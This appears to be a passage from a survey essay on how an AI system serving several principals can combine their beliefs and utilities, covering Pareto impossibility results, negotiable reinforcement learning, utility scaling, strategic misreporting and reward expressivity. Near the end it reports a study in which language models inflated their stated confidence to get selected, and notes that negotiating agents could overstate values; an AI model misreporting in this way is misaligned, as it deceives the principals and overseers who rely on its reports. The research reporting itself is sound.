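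If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, a red cake changes them to $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so the robot carries out the bet. If the cake is green, the weights shift the other way. When principals share beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

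This avoids Mongin's impossibility because the objective no longer assigns a fixed utility to each outcome. Alice eating the cake counts for more when the cake is red, even though Alice doesn't value it more in that case.

The table compares the bet with the split, both before the robot sees the cake and after it sees that the cake is red. Each principal's expected utility uses that principal's own beliefs, except under ex-post maximin.

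| Rule | Bet before | Split before | Bet after | Split after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum, fixed | 54 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Weights shifting from 0.5 each | 27 | 20 | 27 | 20 |
| Ex-ante maximin | 27 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Ex-post maximin | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Ex-ante maximin chooses the bet beforehand and the split afterwards, as it did with the coin. The equal-weight sum now reverses its choice too, which it never did while everyone used the same probabilities. Shifting the weights removes the reversal. So does giving the robot a single set of probabilities of its own, because the split then has a higher total whatever the color. But that robot rejects a bet that Alice and Bob both want. Disagreement about the facts therefore makes dominance conflict with the Pareto principle even for the weighted sum, which had satisfied both.

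The shift can become extreme over time. Suppose a machine fails on 80 nights out of 200. Ann gave each night's failure a probability of 40% and Bob gave it 50%, and neither ever revised that figure. The ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's grows by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.5}\right)^{120}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.5}\right)^{80}\approx 56,$$

so if they started equal, Ann ends up with about 98% of the total weight. Bob's forecast was only ten percentage points off. If he had learned from the record, his forecasts would have moved toward Ann's and the ratio would have levelled off.

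Critch and Russell assume that the principals' initial beliefs are common knowledge and that neither wants to revise them after learning what the other thinks. This is a demanding assumption. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their updated probabilities are common knowledge, then those updated probabilities must be equal. So the principals in the theorem must have started from different probabilities, not just seen different evidence.

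If Bob has evidence that Alice lacks, she should learn from him before betting against him. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for his information. Critch also points out that the theorem does not determine the starting weights. A policy that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal, but Bob would not agree to it if he had a better alternative.

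### Negotiable reinforcement learning

Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), built a small agent that follows the theorem. Their method combines the two principals' views into a single planning problem. An imaginary coin toss, weighted by the principals' starting weights, determines both which principal is right about how the world works and whose utility counts. The agent never sees the result. As it acts, it updates its probability for each result by Bayes' rule, which changes the weights exactly as the theorem requires.

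The researchers used FrozenLake, a simple grid in which an agent moves one square at a time toward a goal. Principal 1 wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20% chance of slipping to a neighboring square. The agent computed an approximate policy using 331 sample values of its uncertainty.

In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves, and it turned toward goal 1. Principal 2 had given those eight successes a probability of $0.8^8$, about 0.17, and principal 1 had given them a probability of 1, so principal 1's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In a slippery world, the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

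The researchers also estimated how the losing principal would rate the agent at each point on its path, by running 100 simulations from that point in a world that worked as the loser believed. Principal 2 stayed optimistic until the agent turned around at the ninth frame, and then expected much less. Principal 1 lost all hope at the first slip. A principal in that position has a reason to stop cooperating, and the theorem does not cover cases where they can do so.

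These experiments illustrate the theorem in one small grid, with beliefs the researchers set by hand. They do not test whether people would accept such an agent. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, admired the idea but thought its heavy assumptions, including that principals will insist on Pareto optimality, made it much less practical.

Russell's later work with other colleagues focused on a different problem. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that maximises the sum of several people's payoffs but has to learn what they want from their behavior, which gives them a reason to mislead it.

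### Agreement for opposite reasons

A more basic objection is that Alice and Bob's agreement should not count. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin calls an agreement *spurious* when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons.

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbor. One group in the poor country expects the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, and they would welcome that change. The other group wants to preserve the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organization is willing to pay for it. Mongin thinks the organization should not treat this agreement as a reason to build.

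He argues that whoever decides for a group needs reasons, and that a bare preference is not a reason. The Pareto principle allows the decision-maker to rely only on the members' preferences and their reasons for them. If those reasons conflict, the principle provides no way to judge between them. The members' agreement therefore doesn't oblige the decision-maker to build the bridge, although it doesn't count against building it either.

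The cake bet fits this description. Suppose Alice and Bob assigned the same probability $q$ to the cake being red. Alice would prefer the bet only if $q$ were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3, so no shared belief would make both prefer the bet. If $q$ were between 1/3 and 2/3, both would prefer to split the cake.

Mongin extends the objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. One group wants only the first result and the other only the second, but each likes its own result enough to accept both. Mongin denies that this agreement is binding.

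That seems too strict for a shared assistant. If Ann gets the cluster on Monday and Bob on Tuesday, each might have preferred both nights, but their agreement is an ordinary compromise and neither has made a mistake. In the cake case, at least one of Alice and Bob is wrong about the odds.

Like the full-information argument, the objection is weaker when the AI system is the principals' own agent. Critch and Russell compare Alice and Bob's robot to an arbiter for two people who have bet \$100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. An arbiter who refused to pay the winner because the bettors had contradictory beliefs would be useless to them.

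But those two people know they are betting. Under the theorem, every observation that the principals predicted differently settles a bet, including many bets they never discussed. Ann and Bob might agree to bet a night's computing time on the weather without realizing that their forecasts of machine failures will determine who controls the cluster next year. Designers could instead keep the weights fixed and carry out only the bets the principals explicitly agree to. This would leave some mutually attractive bets unmade, but nobody would lose influence they hadn't knowingly risked.

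### Combining values and beliefs separately

If spurious agreements do not count, an objective can maximise expected utility without a dictator. In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler applied the Pareto principle only to prospects whose results depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. They showed that the objective's utilities must then be a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted average of their probabilities.

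Averaging probabilities causes trouble when new information arrives. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) illustrates this with two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. There are three possible states: the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon. The first man wins in the first state and loses in the others.

The first man gives the three states probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, while the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. For both men, winning is worth 1 and not fighting is worth 0. Losing is worth −5 to the first man and 0 to the second, who does not mind dying. They then learn that the second man does not have a better weapon.

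| Expected utility of the duel | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Second man | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Average utilities and average probabilities | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Average utilities and geometric average of probabilities | −0.74 | 0.01 |

Both men want to fight throughout, but their agreement is spurious. Before the news, the averaged probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Updating these averages by Bayes' rule gives the first two states 0.83 and 0.17, which makes the duel worth 0.08, so the group should plan to fight if there is no better weapon. But if each man updates his own probabilities and we then average the results, the first two states get 0.72 and 0.28, which makes the duel worth −0.19, so the group abandons its plan.

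This happens because the news raises the second man's probabilities for the remaining states more than the first man's. The first had given those states a total probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3, and each man divides his probabilities for them by his own total. The second man's opinion about who is stronger therefore has more influence on the average than before.

Dietrich's rule averages utilities in the ordinary way but combines probabilities by multiplication:

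$$p(s)\propto \prod_i p_i(s)^{b_i}.$$

The weights $b_i$ are nonnegative and sum to 1, and we rescale the combined probabilities so that they also sum to 1. This rescaling cancels any number that divides all of one person's probabilities, so the group reaches the same result whether it combines its members' probabilities before or after the news.

Dietrich proves that, with three or more states and the principals' utilities held fixed, this is the only kind of rule that meets three conditions:

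- the objective follows Bayes' rule when everyone receives the same information;
- if the principals agree about the probability of every event and are all indifferent between two options, so is the objective;
- small changes in the principals' preferences never cause a sudden jump in the objective.

The second condition applies the Pareto principle even more narrowly than Gilboa and colleagues do. Dietrich argues for this because people can agree about an event for contradictory reasons. Two people may both expect Brexit to harm the British economy, one because she believes that government advisers predicted harm and are reliable, the other because he believes that they denied it and are usually wrong.

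A drawback of geometric averaging is that it can change a probability the principals agree on. Suppose Ann gives heavy rain, light rain and dry weather probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and Bob gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both put the chance of rain at 50%. With equal weights, the geometric averages are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. Rescaling these to sum to 1 lowers the chance of rain to about 44%. If we treated all rain as one state, the chance would stay at 50%. An ordinary average gives 50% either way. Dietrich replies that people's own probabilities also change when they start to think in finer categories, so the ordinary average is less stable in practice than it looks.

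A principal who gives a state zero probability also rules it out for everyone if their beliefs have any weight. This is dangerous if the principal is overconfident but useful if they have evidence. Mongin describes two people who each draw a ball from an urn containing mostly black balls, replace it, and see only their own ball. Suppose 5% of the balls are white and both people draw white. Each then thinks there is only a 5% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, because the other person probably drew black. Anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the number is even.

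The ordinary average of the two answers is still 5%. But if each person gives probabilities for all four combinations of balls, the geometric average is correct. Each person has ruled out the combinations in which their own ball is black, so the only combination left is the one in which both balls are white.

Geometric averaging is not always better, however. Pivato and Tchouante (2022) argue in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that different situations call for different ways of combining beliefs.

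Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, keeps the ordinary average of probabilities but also specifies the weights. His rule rescales each person's utilities so that their worst result is 0 and their best is 1, then adds them up. The averaged belief gives equal weight to everyone who is not indifferent between all options.

He derives this rule from six conditions, for groups of at least three people. The most distinctive condition applies when a person who was indifferent about everything forms preferences. If the group ranked two options equally and this person now prefers one, the group must prefer it too, provided that the person's beliefs and the group's earlier beliefs agree on the probabilities of each option's results. Another condition requires the group to trade off people's expected utilities in the same way from case to case. The others are milder, and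 include treating everyone alike and not letting anyone impose their beliefs on the group.

The formula also works for two people. In the cake example, half a cake becomes worth 2/3, so splitting the cake scores 4/3 and giving it all to either person scores 1. The rule therefore splits the cake. Dietrich's formula with equal weights also splits it, because both kinds of average give red and green equal probabilities.

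The two rules give different results for the duel. On Brandl's scale, the first man's utility is 0 for losing, 5/6 for not fighting and 1 for winning. The second man's is still 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. The duel scores 1 whoever wins and not fighting scores 5/6, so Brandl's rule recommends the duel from the start. Here the choice of utility scale matters more than the choice between the two averages. In other cases, Brandl's rule can recommend abandoning a plan it recommended earlier, for the same reason as any rule that averages probabilities.

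### Principals who are unsure of the odds

The impossibility results still hold in some cases when principals have ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. Suppose Alice considers any chance of a red cake between 50% and 90% plausible, and prefers one option to another only if it is better under every probability in that range. Bob does the same with a range of 30% to 70%. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that an objective that compares options in the same way can satisfy the Pareto principle and give both principals positive weight if their ranges overlap, as they do here between 50% and 70%. If the ranges did not overlap, the objective would have to ignore either Alice or Bob.

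Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that this escape is narrower than it looks. He allows people to find some probabilities more plausible than others. Each probability distribution $p$ has a number $c(p)$, which is 0 for the most plausible distributions and higher for less plausible ones. A person ranks option $x$ at least as high as $y$ if, for every $p$,

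$$\text{expected utility of }x + c(p)\ \ge\ \text{expected utility of }y.$$

The more plausible a distribution is, the less $x$ may fall short of $y$ under it.

Nakamura assumes that for each person there are two results where only that person prefers one to the other. The Pareto principle then requires the objective's utility to be a weighted sum, and everyone with a positive weight must share at least one most plausible distribution. If Alice finds 61% most plausible and Bob 60%, the objective has to ignore one of them, even if each considers the other's figure almost as plausible.

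*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people whose beliefs are too vague to rank some options. It extends the Pareto principle to account for these unexpressed opinions, and reaches another impossibility even when everyone considers the same set of probabilities plausible. The paper also attributes this impossibility to spurious agreement. A weaker principle that excludes such agreement lets the group combine its members' beliefs, but the group must then keep every combination of the probabilities they find plausible.

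### Leaving the forecast to the system

Pivato and Tchouante argue that a theorem about fairness should not determine the group's beliefs, because how to weigh people's interests is an ethical question and what to believe is a question about evidence. They use a form of the Pareto principle that applies only to prospects for which everyone's probabilities become almost identical. This form is enough to make the objective a weighted sum of utilities, but it doesn't restrict the objective's probabilities.

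This division suits an AI system that has better evidence than its principals. A delivery planner could take the firms' goals as given but make its own fuel-price forecast, using the firms' forecasts and market data as evidence.

A firm that thinks the planner's forecast is wrong may still object. It will expect less from that planner than from one that relied on the firm's own forecast, and may prefer to build one for itself. Critch and Russell worry that countries could do the same. If two countries cannot agree on a policy for a powerful AI system they would own together, each may build its own and rush to finish first, with less time to make it safe.

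## Comparing the principals' utilities, and getting honest reports

The examples so far have assumed that a utility of 4 is as much for Ann as it is for Bob, but their choices between gambles cannot confirm this. Suppose the assistant must choose between option X, which gives Ann 10 and Bob 1, and option Y, which gives each of them 4. The table shows two ways of rewriting Bob's numbers that describe his preferences equally well.

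| Bob's numbers | X | Y | Sum selects | Maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 1 | 4, 4 | X (11 to 8) | Y (4 to 1) |
| Multiplied by 10 | 10, 10 | 4, 40 | Y (44 to 20) | X (10 to 4) |
| With 5 added | 10, 6 | 4, 9 | X (16 to 13) | X (6 to 4) |

Multiplying Bob's numbers reverses the choices of both rules. Adding 5 to them instead raises both totals equally, so the sum still selects X. But maximin switches to X, because Bob's utility under X rises from 1 to 6 and the lowest utility in either option is now Ann's 4 under Y.

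### Units and levels

The sum selects X because Ann gains 6 from it and Bob loses 3. Only gains and losses affect the choice, so designers need a common unit for the two scales but not a common zero.

When no risk is involved, maximin only requires comparing the principals' utility levels to find who is worse off. Any change that keeps all the numbers in the same order does not affect its choice. If we replace every original number with its base-10 logarithm, X becomes (1, 0) and Y becomes about (0.6, 0.6). Maximin still selects Y, but the sum switches from X to Y.

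The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that if an objective can compare people's gains in utility but not their levels, it has to be the sum of their utilities. Blackorby and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version. They assume anonymity, a preference for any option that gives everyone more, and that adding a constant to one person's utility for every option doesn't change the ranking.

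The proof is short for two people. The options (10, 1) and (4, 7), with Ann's utility listed first and Bob's second, both total 11. By anonymity, (4, 7) is as good as (7, 4). Subtracting 7 from Ann's utility and 1 from Bob's in both (10, 1) and (7, 4) leaves (3, 0) and (0, 3). These are equally good by anonymity, so the original options are too. With more people, we repeat the sorting and subtracting until nothing is left. If one option has a higher total, we can lower everyone's utility in it equally until the totals match. The lowered option is then as good as the other, so the original was better.

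Being able to compare utility levels as well as gains makes few additional objectives possible. Blackorby and colleagues report a 1978 theorem by Robert Deschamps and Gevers for three or more people. It assumes anonymity and the strong Pareto principle. It also assumes that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it, and that in at least one case the objective does not favor the better-off of two people. Under these assumptions, the objective must be either leximin or a rule that always prefers a higher total. If it must also be continuous, it can only be the sum.

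Rawls thought that maximin requires less knowledge than adding utilities, which is true for definite results but not for utilities that come from gambles. Suppose we judge that Ann and Bob are equally badly off with no computing time and equally well off with a whole night. Those two judgements fix Bob's scale relative to Ann's, so we can also compare their gains. Ex-ante maximin therefore needs a common zero as well as the common unit that the sum needs.

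We might also judge that Ann is better off than Bob when each has half a night, although both have a utility of 1.5. In that case, utilities based on gambles do not measure how well off they are.

### Whether gambles measure welfare

Sen raised this objection against Harsanyi, and John Weymark developed it in a 1991 survey of their debate. As Mongin and Pivato explain, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides a utility function whose expected value matches a person's choices, but it does not show that only this function ranks prospects correctly. If we cube all of Ann's expected utilities, her ranking of prospects stays the same, and we lose only the convenient expected-value formula. Her indifference between half a night and a 37.5% chance of a whole one reflects her attitude to risk, and need not mean that half a night does her 37.5% as much good.

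Suppose the true benefit to each person is the square root of the utility we derived from gambles. A whole night is then worth 2 and half a night about 1.22. Splitting the night produces a total benefit of 2.45, and giving it all to one person produces 2. But the equal-weight sum of the gamble-based utilities is 3 for splitting the night and 4 for giving it to one person. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the assistant would still have to add up the gamble-based utilities, but their sum would not be total welfare.

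Mongin and Pivato separate two claims in this objection. The first, that gamble-based utilities might not measure welfare, is correct as a matter of logic. The second, that these utilities do not measure welfare, needs separate evidence. Mongin and Pivato think the harshest critics treat the second claim as if it followed from the first.

Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Mongin defended Harsanyi more directly in 2012. They consider someone who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare and also accepts Harsanyi's conditions for gambles. In the square-root example, these two commitments conflict, because total welfare favors the split, while any weighted sum of the gamble-based utilities favors giving the night to one person. If there are enough outcomes to compare, the conflict disappears only when gamble-based utility and welfare are the same apart from their zero points and units.

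A utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must therefore accept his measure of welfare too. Someone persuaded by Sen can still reject one of the conditions, such as the requirement that the objective maximise expected utility. Without that requirement, though, an assistant can lose the consistency over time that made the sum attractive.

### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Designers can avoid judging anyone's welfare by scaling each principal's utilities from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, then adding them. Brandl's rule for principals with different beliefs does this. Economists call the method *relative utilitarianism*, and Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived it from a set of axioms in 1999.

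The result can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara have to pick a day for cluster maintenance. Ann and Bob prefer Monday to Tuesday, and Cara prefers Tuesday. Somebody then adds Friday, which falls just before Ann's and Bob's deadlines.

| | Ann | Bob | Cara | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, without Friday on the list | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Tuesday, without Friday on the list | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
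| Monday, with Friday on the list | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Tuesday, with Friday on the list | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Friday | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three prefer Tuesday to Friday, yet adding Friday changes the choice from Monday to Tuesday. Arrow had noticed this sensitivity to clearly inferior options by 1951, according to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024). This sensitivity gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list of options, since Cara could get Tuesday just by proposing Friday.

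Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, argue that extra options can provide useful information. They borrow an example in which four of five kindergarten children prefer option $x$ to option $y$. The four get 1,001 toys each under $x$ and 1,000 under $y$, while the fifth dies under $x$ and is cured under $y$. The rankings of $x$ and $y$ alone don't show how much is at stake for the fifth child. If we also consider outcomes in which one of the other children dies, an extra toy is worth almost nothing on that child's scale. Similarly, including Friday as an option shows that Ann and Bob care much less about Monday versus Tuesday than about keeping their deadlines clear.

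Peitler and Schlag prove that if an objective maximises expected utility, treats everyone alike and satisfies the strong Pareto principle, it must depend on the other options on the list, on options outside it, or on both. If it may depend only on options on the list, their remaining conditions lead to 0–1 scaling over the list. If it may depend on options outside the list but must not change when someone shortens the list, those conditions lead to 0–1 scaling over all possible options, which is Dhillon and Mertens's rule.

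Scaling utilities over every possible outcome would stop Cara's trick, but somebody has to decide which outcomes count as possible. Peitler and Schlag criticise another theory for letting a planner justify nearly any decision by choosing which outcomes are relevant. An assistant's designers could do much the same by including or excluding a remote disaster.

The scaling also discards real differences in how much people have at stake. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives the example of an item that one person values at \$100 and another at \$50. It seems reasonable to give it to the person who values it more, but after scaling, both values are 1. Relative utilitarianism is easier to defend as a way to give people equal influence than as a measure of their welfare.

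*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids utility scales by using each person's ranking of all the policies an AI system could follow. One of its rules scores a policy by adding up the share of possible policies that each person ranks below it. Doubling someone's utilities doesn't change these shares. But the shares depend on which policies are possible, so new capabilities could change how the existing policies rank.

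### The missing zero in learned rewards

Developers often learn what people want by showing them two answers to the same prompt and recording which they prefer. The usual statistical model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives the probability that someone prefers answer $y$ to answer $z$ as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}},$$

where $r$ is the reward that the model learns for each answer. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 5 to both leaves the probability unchanged. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) lists two common ways to fix the zero point: make the rewards sum to zero, or give one chosen item a reward of zero. Another approach, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) mentions, is to use the rewards only for comparisons and rankings.

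Any of these works for a single reward model, but maximin compares reward levels between groups. In the earlier example, 90% of users want brief answers and 10% want full explanations. Suppose the majority's reward model scores brief answers 2 higher than full ones, and the minority's scores full ones 3 higher than brief ones. Which answer maximin picks then depends on where each model's zero point is set. Each pair below gives the majority's reward first.

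| What each group's zero represents | Brief answer | Full explanation | Maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brief answer | 0, 0 | −2, 3 | Brief |
| The full explanation | 2, −3 | 0, 0 | Full |
| The average of the two | 1, −1.5 | −1, 1.5 | Full |

The average over users favors brief answers by $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.5$ in every row.

When every group's reward is set to zero at the same reference answer, maximin departs from that answer only if another is better for every group. The reference therefore works like the fallback in a negotiation. A natural choice is the answer the model would have given before training, because each group's reward then measures what it gained from the training.

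The zero point can also be each group's least preferred answer, as in an example from *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024), where each group's favorite is worth 1. Adding an answer that the minority hates then makes it look better off under all the others, so maximin may stop protecting the minority.

The unit is also unreliable, because it depends on how consistently people choose. A difference of 2 means someone picks the answer they prefer 88% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%. If the minority's raters were hurried and picked full explanations only 73% of the time, the model would learn a difference of 1 instead of 3. The minority would then have less influence on the sum, even though they cared as much as before.

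The problem is worse if developers pool the comparisons. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. The paper reports that two comparisons per person can reveal the mix of preferences under certain assumptions, and that response times may also help show how strongly people feel. These methods can recover differences in reward, but the zero point that maximin needs still comes from an assumption in the statistical model, not from people's answers.

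### Exaggerating and pleading hardship

If designers ask the principals for their utilities instead, the principals may lie. In the earlier choice between X and Y, the sum selects X and Bob gets 1. If Bob multiplies his reported utilities by 10, the sum selects Y and he gets 4, while Ann drops from 10 to 4. The same exaggeration would hurt Bob under maximin, because it would make him look well off and switch the choice from Y to X.

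A different lie works under maximin. When both are honest, maximin selects Y and Ann gets 4. If she subtracts 4 from her utilities, she reports 6 for X and 0 for Y. The lowest reported utility is now 1 under X and 0 under Y, so maximin selects X. Ann gets 10 and Bob gets 1, although Ann was not worse off than Bob under either option. This lie would not change which option has the larger sum, because it lowers both sums by the same amount.

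Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 removes both tricks. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) lists this as one of the reasons for such scaling. But people can still misreport their utilities for options between their best and worst. In the maintenance example with Friday on the list, Ann could report 0 for Tuesday instead of 0.9. Tuesday's total would fall to 1.9, and Monday would win with 2.

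When the assistant maximizes the sum, payments can make honesty worthwhile. Suppose each unit of utility is worth \$1 to both Ann and Bob, and anyone whose report changes the choice pays for what the others lose. When the assistant selects X, Ann pays \$3, because Bob gets 1 instead of the 4 he would have had without her. If Bob exaggerated to obtain Y, he would gain 3 but have to pay \$6 for Ann's loss. This could suit firms that share a delivery planner, but it suits people with very different incomes less well, since a richer person can pay more for a smaller benefit.

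The economist Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if there are at least three options and people may value them in any way, payments can make honesty everyone's best strategy only for rules that maximise a weighted sum, possibly with a fixed bonus for some options. Under these conditions, payments therefore cannot make honesty everyone's best strategy for maximin.

### Learning from principals who may mislead

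An AI system can also learn what people want by watching what they do, as the robot does in the *multi-principal assistance games* of Fickinger and colleagues.

They apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that some incentive to mislead is nearly unavoidable. Without payments, the robot can give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if it limits itself to two possible outcomes, lets one person choose, or picks between such procedures at random.

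Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find a successful lie for a common learning method, in which the robot matches the average of what people demonstrate. Suppose Ann spends 20% of her demonstration tidying and Bob wants the robot to spend 50% of its time on it. Bob can get this by tidying for 80% of his own demonstration, which brings the average to 50%. An earlier version of the work found, in a small simulated grid, that one person's best demonstration was honest with one partner and misleading with another whose preferences were more opposed to their own.

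Their remedy is for the robot to learn from actions that matter to the people who perform them. Someone who tidies all day to influence a robot has still spent the day tidying. Let $\beta$ be how much people care about the results of their own demonstration relative to the robot's later behavior. If all utilities are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, nobody gains by misleading the robot when $\beta$ is greater than $M$. For a single action, this is because choosing a worse action lowers the person's utility by at least $\beta \times 1$, since whole-number utilities differ by at least 1, while the robot's response can add at most $M$.

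This condition is demanding. If utilities run from 0 to 10, the demonstration has to matter more than ten times as much as what the robot does afterwards, but people usually build robots because the later work matters more. With utilities that are not whole numbers, the required $\beta$ can be much larger. Smaller values of $\beta$ still help. In a vote among three people with three options, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 1 reduces the share of possible preferences for which a voter can gain by lying from 1/3 to 1/9.

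Fickinger and colleagues also propose having the robot work with each person in turn and reward only actions that person has not already chosen. People who prefer rewards sooner will choose actions in order of preference, revealing their whole ranking. The robot then chooses partly at random, with higher odds for actions that people chose early. In the worst case, the ratio of the best possible total utility to the expected total grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of actions. The earlier version assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1, so the method encourages honest reports but assumes a common scale for comparing utilities.

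Strategic feedback causes similar problems in language models. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can manipulate both the sum-based method of Zhong and colleagues and MaxMin-RLHF, which applies maximin to groups of users. Under the sum-based method, one dishonest rater can make the result almost worthless by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including that rater, really cares about. But with $k$ raters, a method that never rewards lying achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total in the worst case, because it must either follow one rater or choose between two fixed results.

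They suggest taking the median of the raters' preferences for each feature instead of the average. Suppose three raters value a feature at −1, 2 and 5. If the third reports 50 instead, the average jumps from 2 to 17 but the median stays at 2. If the system can adjust each feature independently, raters have only a small incentive to lie, and it shrinks with more data. But the median treats someone who truly cares a great deal the same as someone who exaggerates. If 90% of users agree about a feature, the other 10% have no influence on it, and protecting such minorities was the main reason to use maximin.

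AI systems that report on a principal's behalf may misreport too. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asked language models to state their confidence in answers they had already given. When higher confidence made selection more likely, their reported confidence rose by 0.218 on average, and 95.8% of eligible agents moved above the cutoff. Rewarding accurate confidence reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still moved above the cutoff. The experiment tested reports of confidence, not utilities, but a firm's negotiating agent could have a similar reason to overstate what a delivery is worth.

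Designers could also stop trying to obtain honest reports. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a method in which each principal chooses how strongly to push a shared language model toward its own goal as the model writes, knowing that the others will do the same. The result depends on how the principals respond to one another instead of on fixed weights. The principals don't have to report their utilities, but the designers no longer decide how much each principal counts.

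## Whether a single reward function can express each rule

Once designers have put the principals' utilities on a common scale, they still have to make a system pursue the objective. The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step the system is in some state, such as "the cluster is free and Ann's job is waiting", and takes an action. A *reward function* $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its *return* is the expected total reward. Most methods multiply a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$ before adding it to the total, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Training searches for a policy with a high return.

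The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, look for the exact conditions under which this is true. It is true of the weighted-sum rule. Let $R_i$ be principal $i$'s reward function and $J_i(\pi)$ the return of policy $\pi$ under it. If we train on

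$$R(s,a)=\sum_i w_i R_i(s,a),$$

the return is $\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi)$, because expected values add. Any method that can train a system on one reward function can therefore train it on a weighted sum, as long as the principals share a discount factor and agree about how the world works.

### Only weighted sums of returns

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward function can express an objective that depends only on the principals' returns, $J_1,\dots,J_n$, only if some weighted sum of the principals' reward functions also expresses it. By their definition, a reward function expresses an objective if both rank all policies in the same order. Requiring only the same best policy would be easier to satisfy, but training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the others matters too.

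The proof resembles that of Harsanyi's theorem. A policy determines how often the system takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The return under any reward function is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so it is linear in the frequencies. If two policies give every principal $i$ the same return $J_i$, the objective ranks them equally, so $R$ must too. A linear function that stays the same whenever all the $J_i$ do must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant. Harsanyi could use every possible lottery over results, but Skalse and Abate have only the frequencies that some policy can produce, so they also show that policies can vary these frequencies slightly in every relevant direction.

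The theorem excludes the Nash product and the mixture of average and minimum, except in special cases. It also excludes a strict ranking of principals, in which a user's return only breaks ties in the operator's return, and the rule of maximising one principal's return once another's has reached a guaranteed minimum.

Skalse and Abate give one exception for maximin, which is that if the same principal has the lowest return under every policy, that principal's reward function expresses the rule. They overlook a second exception, which occurs when all the principals rank the policies in the same order. Suppose Bob's return is always twice Ann's minus 2. His return is lower than hers when hers is below 2 and higher when hers is above 2. But the lower of the two returns always rises with Ann's, so her reward function ranks policies as maximin does.

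Ex-ante maximin ranks the coin toss above both of its results. No expected reward can produce that ranking, even if the reward depends on everything that has happened.

Ex-post maximin depends on more than expected returns, so the theorem does not cover it. For a single night, the lower of Ann's and Bob's utilities is itself a reward function. Over several nights, adding up that reward no longer matches the rule, because giving Ann Monday and Bob Tuesday scores 0 on both nights although each ends up with 4. Adding the running totals to the state fixes this, with a single reward at the end equal to the lower total.

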